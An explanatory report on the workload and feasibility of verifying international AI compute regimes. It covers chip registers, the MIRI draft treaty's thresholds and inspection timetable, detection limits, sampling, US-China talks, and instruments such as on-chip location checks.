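# The administrative and verification burden of AI compute regimes that cover many states and firms

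## What a compute regime counts and checks

A compute regime is a set of national or international rules that limits or monitors the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or tracking the specialised chips on which AI runs. Two governments or a hundred could agree to such rules. Each extra state and firm adds forms to file, records to keep and buildings to visit. Whether a regime with many members could handle this work depends largely on the quantities involved, starting with the items its inspectors would count.

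### Chips, clusters and sites

An AI chip is a processor that specialises in multiplying very large grids of numbers, the arithmetic AI needs most. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use these chips for training, the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer its users. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations on decimal numbers, and many proposals for a compute regime set limits on this total.

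Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates of who holds the world's AI chips, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

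Converting chips into H100 equivalents (H100e) requires choosing a number format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100e as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The paper is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race towards AI that outperforms people at everything. A chip designed to favour one format would score differently under a rule based on another. A real treaty would have to specify the format, because the score determines which buildings exceed the threshold. Counting operations in either format leaves out a chip's memory and the speed of its links to other chips, which also matter in training, though Scher and colleagues think they matter less than raw speed.

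Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so operators wire them together. A cluster is a set of AI chips that can work on one task over a network, and a data centre is the building that supplies its power and cooling. Here, a site means a building or campus that holds one or more clusters under the rules. It is hard to say where a cluster ends, because chips in separate rooms or towns can work together if the connection is fast enough. Scher and colleagues cover any set of chips above 16 H100e if the chips share a location, have links of more than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or work together on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold, but three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would. Seven TPUv7s there would also just exceed it, by Epoch AI's conversion rate.

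### Why the rules aim at chips

A government that wanted to restrain AI could in principle try to control its data, algorithms, engineers or chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and customs officers can stop. A large cluster also draws enough electricity to be conspicuous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, adds that frontier developers cannot do without chips and that TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones.

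Chips are a proxy for what people worry about, which is what an AI system can do. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. They instead limit the amount of computation, with a ban above 10^24 FLOP and a duty to report and seek approval above 10^22 FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for concentrating on chips rather than data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to spot, and advances in distributed training will let developers split one model's training across many sites. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor from the factory onwards.

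The firm that uses AI chips often doesn't own them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The cloud company can count the chips, but the AI company knows what they are computing, so a regime needs information from both. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that an AI company under pressure at home can rent capacity in another country.

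### Declare, register, inspect, follow up

Scher and Thiergart define verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Most designs build this confidence through the same repeated cycle.

A compute regime starts with a declaration, in which a firm or state reports what it holds. Firms count their holdings and report them to a national authority, which can legally compel them to do so. Under the draft treaty, each state has 120 days to locate every covered cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues expect national authorities to use mandatory reporting, chip distributors' sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and, where they suspect smuggling, the police. They think facilities above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and intelligence services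 could probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about facilities of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. So the smaller the clusters a regime covers, the more it depends on honest declarations.

The declarations feed a chip register, which records each covered chip's identity, owner and location. In the draft, each state compiles its own register and sends it to an international technical body. The register lists the type, quantity and location of the chips, their serial numbers where they exist, and how the chips connect. States update it at least every 90 days. They also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the body's approval. Broken chips count as working until the body has certified their destruction. This prevents states from hiding working chips by reporting them as broken, but it also means that every disposal needs certification.

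Inspectors then have to verify the register. In a basic inspection, which needs little technology, they count the chips, compare the count with the register, and leave security cameras so that chips cannot be removed unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, given access. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would extend inspections to chip factories, to check how many chips they produce, and to AI developers, where inspectors would interview staff and read documents and perhaps code.

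Counting chips establishes where they are but reveals little about how they are used, which is much harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster, through some mix of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running declared workloads to see whether the results match. For training runs between their two FLOP limits, inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present and give written approval. Both countries would also run their own verification alongside the technical body's, so national budgets would cover part of the cost of inspection.

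Some checks do not require a visit from a foreign inspector. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study of how to confirm that exported chips stay where the buyer said they would, lists remote walkthroughs, in which an auditor directs a live video tour, and random return requests, in which the buyer must send chips back at short notice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company verifies the notification before it gives access to the machines. The cloud company then does work that an inspector would otherwise do, but the Board says self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight.

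The regime has to follow up when the numbers disagree or a tip arrives. Its strongest tool is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected undeclared site at another state's request. Under the draft treaty, the host state must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, both states must approve the inspectors, and no state faces more than 20 such visits a year. The decision requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. As worded, either could block a visit to its own territory, which seems a serious weakness in a scheme designed for two states that distrust each other.

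### Measuring the load

The workload depends on the number of sites, chips and jurisdictions (separate legal authorities). Each site adds travel and inspection time. Each chip needs an entry in the register, which must be updated when the chip is sold, is moved or fails. Each jurisdiction adds lawmaking and diplomacy.

The numbers of chips, sites and governments in a regime can vary independently. If 100,000 chips are on one campus, the regime has one site, one government and 100,000 register entries. If the same chips are spread over a thousand clusters of a hundred in fifty countries, the register is the same length, but the regime has a thousand sites and fifty governments. Scher and colleagues seem to have anticipated this problem. Their proposed technical body may order a state to consolidate its chips into fewer places, and they suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered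 cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

For inspection itself, the estimate used in later sections is a simple product:

yearly inspector-days = sites × visits per site × inspectors per visit × days per visit

An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day at a site. A hypothetical regime that sends three inspectors to each of 200 sites for two days, four times a year, would need 200 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 4,800 inspector-days a year. Stationing two inspectors at every site all year would take 200 × 2 × 365 = 146,000, about thirty times as many.

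How often inspectors must visit depends on how fast someone could break the rules. Wasil and colleagues want violations detected before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster a hundred times larger, 1,600 H100e, would need about a week if it ran as efficiently. An inspector who visits every three months could easily miss the whole run. Catching it would require either a person or an instrument on site, or machines that keep records the owner cannot falsify between visits. Most of the disagreement about feasibility comes from this choice.

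The formula leaves out two kinds of work. The first is processing reports. Under the draft treaty's 90-day rule, every state files about four register updates a year, plus a notice for each transfer, and analysts have to read them and follow up on discrepancies. The second is dealing with each state, which includes agreeing access rules, approving lists of inspectors, protecting military and commercial secrets, and settling disputes. Even a member with a single small cluster requires most of the second kind, so counting only inspector-days will understate the burden of a many-state regime, one that binds more than the two or three leading AI powers.

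The number of jurisdictions is also hard to determine from existing data. Epoch AI attributes chips to the companies that own them and does not try to identify the countries where they are located, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad.

### Where international talks stand

No binding international compute regime exists. The nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026, and its stated aims are much narrower. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios that the two sides would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com quoted both governments' announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The United States called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, but both quoted passages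 describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Neither passage mentions chips, declarations or inspections.

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, planned around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November, would advance the dialogue. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to keep the American lead.

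In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that September's limited results may already be as much as the US-China relationship can support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that even an incident hotline requires each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and requires the two governments to agree on a threshold for passing those reports on. This would be a small-scale version of the declaration step, and the two countries do not yet have it.

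Calls for something stronger come mostly from outside government. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to show how states could verify such a halt. They concede that the political will is missing and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that inspectors could also use the enforcement of American export controls to try out methods that a later agreement would need.

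If the will did appear, the debate would turn to the workload, on which there are three main views. Some think a regime is manageable because most of the computing power that matters sits in a limited number of large facilities and comes from very few factories. Others accept the aim but think instruments must replace most inspectors, because physical inspection, though usable today, is labour-intensive and cannot monitor continuously (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The most pessimistic think the workload will outgrow any inspectorate, because better algorithms will shrink the cluster needed for a dangerous model and the rules will have to cover more and smaller sites over time.

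## The case that a regime is manageable because chips are concentrated

The case for a manageable regime starts with the fact that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to the memory. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Scher and Thiergart count all the plants that AI chip production needs and get fewer than 20. Inspectors at those plants would see nearly every new AI chip before it reached its buyer.

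*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the one for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, controls a list of goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three manufacturers. The comparison suggests that AI is easier to control than nuclear technology was.

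There are also few buyers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Belfield expects rising costs to keep the number of buyers small. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A run ten thousand times larger looks possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of H100e, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Regulators could therefore concentrate on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world".

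Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping declared chips from breaking the rules, steering new chips into declared facilities, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two stay workable even when the rules cover small clusters, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. If monitoring fails, states can cut the power to a facility or halt production at the handful of plants that make the chips. Finding hidden chips is the first job to fail as clusters shrink. But if the tracking of new chips works, states have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it limits the hardest job to a single search, and any chips the search missed would age, since AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years.

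Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. A task that is feasible in their sense could still require a large staff, and they expect costs to rise as the rules cover smaller clusters and more actors.

The firms are few, but they fall under several governments. The plants and machines are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so even an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need other governments to let inspectors in. Inspections in Taiwan are harder to arrange because many states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they suggest using this as a model. They concede that China is building its own chip supply chain but still think monitoring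 production is quite feasible.

### Why the draft treaty stops at 16 chips

The most detailed plan that relies on this argument is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its size threshold of 16 H100e, which follows from the two training thresholds, is surprisingly low for a view that emphasises giant data centres.

The ban at 10^24 FLOP is below what some leading models used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the ban there to leave a margin, because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and many of their developers had published them for anyone to download. States cannot recall those models, but they can stop people from improving them much by enforcing the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models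 that exist when it starts.

A cluster therefore matters if it can reach these limits in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues estimate that one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in training, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time. At that rate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the ban, which is set a hundred times higher. Someone with an undeclared cluster of 16 could thus easily exceed the reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless, and they call a two-year secret run "somewhat impractical".

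The two-year figure applies to a single cluster. Twenty clusters of 16 chips would reach the banned level of training in about five weeks if they could train one model together without losing speed. The draft therefore counts chips that work on the same job as one cluster, and it forbids owners to rotate small stocks between sites to avoid monitoring. It also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes), because memory helps with this kind of distributed training. These clauses make the evasion illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover that twenty small clusters in different buildings were working together.

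Scher and colleagues also chose 16 to spare hobbyists and because a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. They expect even 16 to be challenging, but they say the technical body might have to reduce it to 8.

### Moving the chips

Most big data centres could meet the 120-day duty to consolidate chips in declared facilities without moving their chips. A site with more than 10,000 H100e can become a monitored facility if the operator can fit it with cameras and physical security. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities. Owners would still own their chips and would use them over a network, as cloud customers already do.

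To ease this burden, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright, subsidise electricity at the shared sites, and pay something for broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. They think the US government could take chips under its constitutional power to seize private property for public use, with compensation.

The technical body can demand further consolidation, so the regime can reduce the number of sites instead of hiring enough inspectors to cover them all. Concentration also makes chips easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues regard consolidation as the only feasible option for now, other than destroying the chips, because today's chips lack the security features that would let inspectors monitor them remotely.

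### The timetable and what detection can do

An appendix to the draft sets deadlines by cluster size. The table lists these deadlines beside the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold. The last three columns give Scher and colleagues' ratings of three detection methods when foreign verifiers use them.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Physical inspection |
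|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | Day 1 | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | somewhat useful | no use | very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | no use | no use | very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | no use | no use | somewhat useful |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. Large clusters come first because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

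On day 1, national and international staff would go to every site above 10,000 H100e to stop anyone removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious movements. By day 10, investigators would have found the clusters above 1,000 H100e from server makers' sales records and interviews with data-centre builders. They would also check other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters and desalination plants, in case one hides a data centre. By day 100, the clusters above 100 H100e would be monitored, smaller sites would be moving their chips, and inspectors would accompany each major shipment. The clusters between 16 and 100 H100e would take up to two years.

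Scher and colleagues expect most chips to come under monitoring quickly, even though most clusters would not. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large items make up most of the total, and they fit it to published data on AI supercomputers. If this assumption holds, the early deadlines cover most of the computing power, and the long search afterwards is for a small remainder. This is the main quantitative support for the view that a regime is manageable, but it depends on a fitted curve, and such curves are least reliable where data are scarce, which here means for small clusters.

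The timetable also depends on a lot of earlier work. Before the treaty starts, governments would already be monitoring domestic clusters above 1,000 H100e, would have places ready to receive relocated chips, and would have trained the staff. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives states 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, including the small ones that the appendix leaves until year 2. On the appendix's schedule, many states would be in breach for well over a year. In their notes, Scher and colleagues also raise the option of a slower start, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100e and 30 more for those above 10,000. They think such stages might better suit the intelligence agencies' capacity but would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

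A site's size determines which detection methods can work. A single H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Its substations, transmission lines and cooling equipment are visible even in public satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. Below that, a data centre looks increasingly like any other building.

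Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts. A 2023 estimate found about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and in 2024 over 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so high electricity use would often have an innocent explanation. The amount of computing power that fits within a given power capacity is also growing, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. A 10-megawatt building that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 16,000 next year and 26,000 the year after.

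At the speeds in the table, 5,000 H100e would reach the banned level of 10^24 in a little over two days. A hidden cluster well below the satellites' limit is therefore large enough to defeat the treaty, and finding it requires other methods. Domestic authorities can use reporting rules, sales records, interviews and sting operations in which officers pose as chip dealers. Scher and colleagues rate most of these as very useful down to 100 H100e, and some down to 16.

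Those methods help much less when the state itself is hiding the chips. Foreign verifiers would depend mainly on sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers, and could then request one of a limited number of challenge inspections. Sales records already miss many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The low figure would be enough for twenty hidden sites of 5,000 chips each.

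Public evidence on how many chips outsiders can locate is limited so far. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house about 15% of the world's leading AI chips. It searched only for large sites and used only public sources, so intelligence agencies should do considerably better. Still, it is much easier to find out who owns a chip than which building it is in.

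### Starting smaller

Some proposals would cut the workload by covering less at first. The simplest is to inspect only the largest clusters. Scher and Thiergart say that in favourable conditions monitoring might need to cover only the world's 50 largest data centres, but they think a regime will more likely have to monitor much more, especially over time. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 post that explains their report to general readers, gives one reason, which is that inspecting only large data centres gives would-be cheaters an incentive to spread a training run across many small ones. The post proposes addressing this with chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones, which would take years to develop.

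Belfield describes another option, in which auditors send coded queries to randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with a training run that its owner has not reported. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Inspectors could also open randomly chosen server racks and compare the contents with the chip register.

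Sampling works well for large stocks because the number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing, and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, whether the owner declared 100,000 chips or 10 million. Sampling is weaker against small diversions from a large total. If a cheater removed 5,000 chips from a world stock of 20 million, or 0.025% of the total, inspectors would need about 12,000 checks for the same chance of detection. That many checks could be done easily with remote queries, and a modest inspectorate might manage them in person. But random checks on declared chips cannot find undeclared sites.

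A third approach limits the number of states. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with the United States and China, which they present as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They would then make annual confidential disclosures of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware behind them, and the locations and capacities of their data centres, and notify each other before major training runs. In a later stage, they would test methods of verifying each other's chip use and negotiate limits, and the results would become the template for a wider treaty. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one item in the second stage.

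A two-state regime would have far fewer authorities to deal with. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls have a similar effect, because fewer governments have to cooperate if fewer countries hold many chips. But Scher and colleagues don't think two states would be enough for long. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up.

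Belfield would bring in other states by controlling who can buy chips. Each country would first regulate its own AI companies, an international agency would certify the national systems, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The draft treaty has a similar rule, which normally approves sales to members and refuses sales to outsiders. Because the supply chain is narrow, governments that want chips have a reason to set up their own reporting systems, which leaves the international body with less to do. That incentive would weaken if another country began exporting comparable chips.

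### What states could verify within a few years

Verifying what the chips compute is a separate task. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could after about five years of serious effort. According to the report, a few years of intense work would probably be enough to do it at scale.

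The leading scheme from Harack and colleagues needs special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres and a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, neither of which exists yet. Computers in the neutral centre would check each side's records for violations without showing the data to the other side. Harack and colleagues see fewer technical obstacles for equipment outside the AI chips, such as network devices, than for new features inside them. They also warn that without political will most AI computation will remain unverifiable.

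This finding is stronger than it may look because Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult assumptions. They assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that treaties may need to cover. Most people who argue that concentrated chips make a regime manageable assume easier conditions on at least the first two points.

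The report by Harack and colleagues gives less support to the claim that the workload is manageable. The scheme works on data centres that the parties already know about. For undeclared ones, Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence operations to limit how much a state can conceal. They also say it is still unclear how difficult and costly it would be to install the network version at scale. The report is not fully independent of the draft treaty, since Scher is one of the report's many co-authors.

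### What the view assumes

Belfield's main assumption is that the most capable AI will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power in a few places. If better algorithms or distributed training changed that, Belfield writes, the proposed institutions would be "much less motivating". Belfield prefers a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which governments would raise over time so that it always covered only a few developers.

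Scher and colleagues use the same facts about chips for a ban set a hundred times lower than Belfield's. If the rules cover any cluster that could reach the ban within two years, the size threshold is 16 H100e in MIRI's draft, but 1,600 H100e with a ban at 10^26 FLOP. At the higher threshold, a regime could ignore every smaller cluster that worked alone, which would remove many of the hardest searches in the timetable. The claim that a regime is manageable is therefore much easier to defend for Belfield's ban than for MIRI's, and anyone who thinks that models well below 10^26 FLOP are dangerous cannot simply rely on the argument for Belfield's.

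Scher and colleagues would also ban research on better training algorithms, because it could cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, making even the low threshold obsolete. The ban adds a second inspection problem, because verifiers would need to interview researchers and track their employment. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

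If the threshold is low, the case depends on states agreeing to consolidate their chips. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other countries by offering access to chips and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. But an executive council, initially with two members, would set policy, approve the budget and amend the treaty. Only council members would pay for the regular budget, which should make joining cheaper for other countries. Even so, a country with a few dozen modest clusters in universities and companies would have to move them, accept foreign inspectors, and obey decisions it had no vote on. Militaries and intelligence agencies might refuse monitoring. The draft treaty allows more limited access at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues worry that other members would find this unfair.

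If enough states refused or delayed, inspectors would have to work wherever owners had put their chips. The main remaining way to reduce the workload would be to raise the size threshold, which would leave larger clusters unmonitored.

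## The case that instruments must replace most inspectors

If owners keep their chips where they are, a regime could cut the work by raising the size threshold or by fitting sites or chips with instruments that report continuously. With instruments, it would send people mainly when a report looks wrong. Supporters of instruments think a many-state regime needs them, because the other way to catch a fast violation is to have inspectors live on site.

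The United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's missile plants after they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Thirty resident inspectors is about 11,000 inspector-days a year for one factory. Quarterly two-day visits by three people to 200 sites would take 4,800, less than half as many.

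### What inspectors did under earlier treaties

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, treat Votkinsk as one of several models of inspection and ask which would suit an AI treaty. During a two-day research event in April 2026, they used an arms control database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that contains 99 compliance mechanisms (provisions for checking that members keep the rules) from 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the inspectors into three groups, namely states that inspect each other, a new organisation that the treaty creates, and an existing organisation that takes on the job.

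In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used an organisation's inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties with many members, the organisations' share was 47.4%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that violators find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

Organisations also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency has cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization has a network of 337 facilities that detect nuclear explosions.

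This history gives useful but limited support for relying on instruments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the ratio without the counts behind it, so a few organisations could account for most of it. The ratio also shows what large regimes chose, not that instruments let them employ fewer people. Instruments can detect an explosion because it shakes the ground, but a banned training run looks much like a permitted one from outside. Andersson Sundén and colleagues concede a similar point. The same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

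Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with three layers of checks. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and any measurements that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member asked. Some anomalies would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state had to make an accusation. The proposal includes this automatic trigger because states have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspect.

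Automatic triggers would fix a weakness in MIRI's draft treaty, under which the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. They would also make the instruments' accuracy matter more, since each false alarm would send inspectors across a border. The network's inputs look inadequate for that purpose. MIRI's draft rates power monitoring as useless for clusters of 1,000 H100e, and a violator would not volunteer measurements. A regime that relied on instruments to monitor small clusters would need to put them on or beside the chips.

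### How a chip proves where it is

On-chip location verification uses the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return. The manufacturer puts a secret number, the private key, inside each chip, and inspectors hold a matching public key that can check the chip's signature. They also run "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which confirms that the reply came from that chip's key. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

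distance from server ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km. It is probably within 1,000 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there would rule out mainland China. The chip's owner can only delay a reply, so cheating on the timing can only make the chip look farther away. A slow network has the same effect even when the chip is where it should be. A 20-millisecond reply would only place the chip within 3,000 km of the server, which would not rule out mainland China, and someone would have to find out why the reply was slow.

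The method is also harder to use near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply in little more than a millisecond to show that the chip had stayed in Vietnam.

Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several ways of locating chips and identifies timing as the most promising. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared timed signals with physical inspection for enforcing export controls. It found the signals more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

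Location checks depend on the private key staying in the chip. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A chip that is switched off or cut off from outside networks cannot reply, so supporters of location checks in the United States still want on-site audits for offline data centres.

### Devices that check what the chips compute

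Scher and Thiergart describe an add-on secure processor for checking what an AI chip is calculating. This small computer sits beside the chip inside a tamper-responding case. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the work the owner declared. It could also control which other chips the AI chip connects to, and answer location checks for an older chip that cannot do so securely. If the case detected tampering, it could destroy the chip.

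A simpler measure limits the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a finished model's text answers to its users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the owner's code.

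Whether isolating a group of chips helps depends on the training threshold. At the speeds in MIRI's draft, 128 H100s would take about three months to reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP ban by themselves, so isolating them would not prevent a violation. With Belfield's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same group would need about 25 years.

Software checks on existing chips could start soon, while the more ambitious devices need years of work.

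| Instrument | Published lead time | Visits it could replace | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies from existing chips | Demonstrated on H100s | Repeat counts of chips | Landmark servers, unexplained delays and silences |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | "Likely implementable" with minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) | Some checks on computation | Rewiring, and monitoring to keep the limits in place |
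| Add-on secure processors | Under two years to design and test one version, then retrofitting (Scher and Thiergart) | Repeat counts and many checks on computation | Fitting, repair, tamper alarms |
| Network devices with a neutral data centre | A few years, given serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Resident inspectors who check computation | Building and guarding the centre, re-running declared work |

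These lead times are long compared with the pace of AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continual revision. A device that took two years to design could reach data centres after the chips and training methods it was made for were out of date.

### What the instruments do to the workload

Instruments reduce the number of visits per site in the formula for inspector-days, but they add other work:

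yearly person-days = routine visits + alarm visits + installation + maintenance

Suppose instruments allowed the 200-site regime to cut routine visits to each site from four a year to one, reducing routine work from 4,800 inspector-days a year to 1,200. If each alarm needed three people for two days, 600 alarms a year, or only three per site, would use up the saving. Keeping two resident inspectors at every site would take 146,000 inspector-days a year, so the regime with instruments could answer about 120 alarms per site each year before it needed as much labor.

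If the aim is to catch fast violations, which quarterly visits could miss, it is fairer to compare instruments with resident inspectors. By that comparison, instruments would save a great deal of labour even with a poor false-alarm rate. They would save far less in a regime meant only to confirm that chips had stayed in place.

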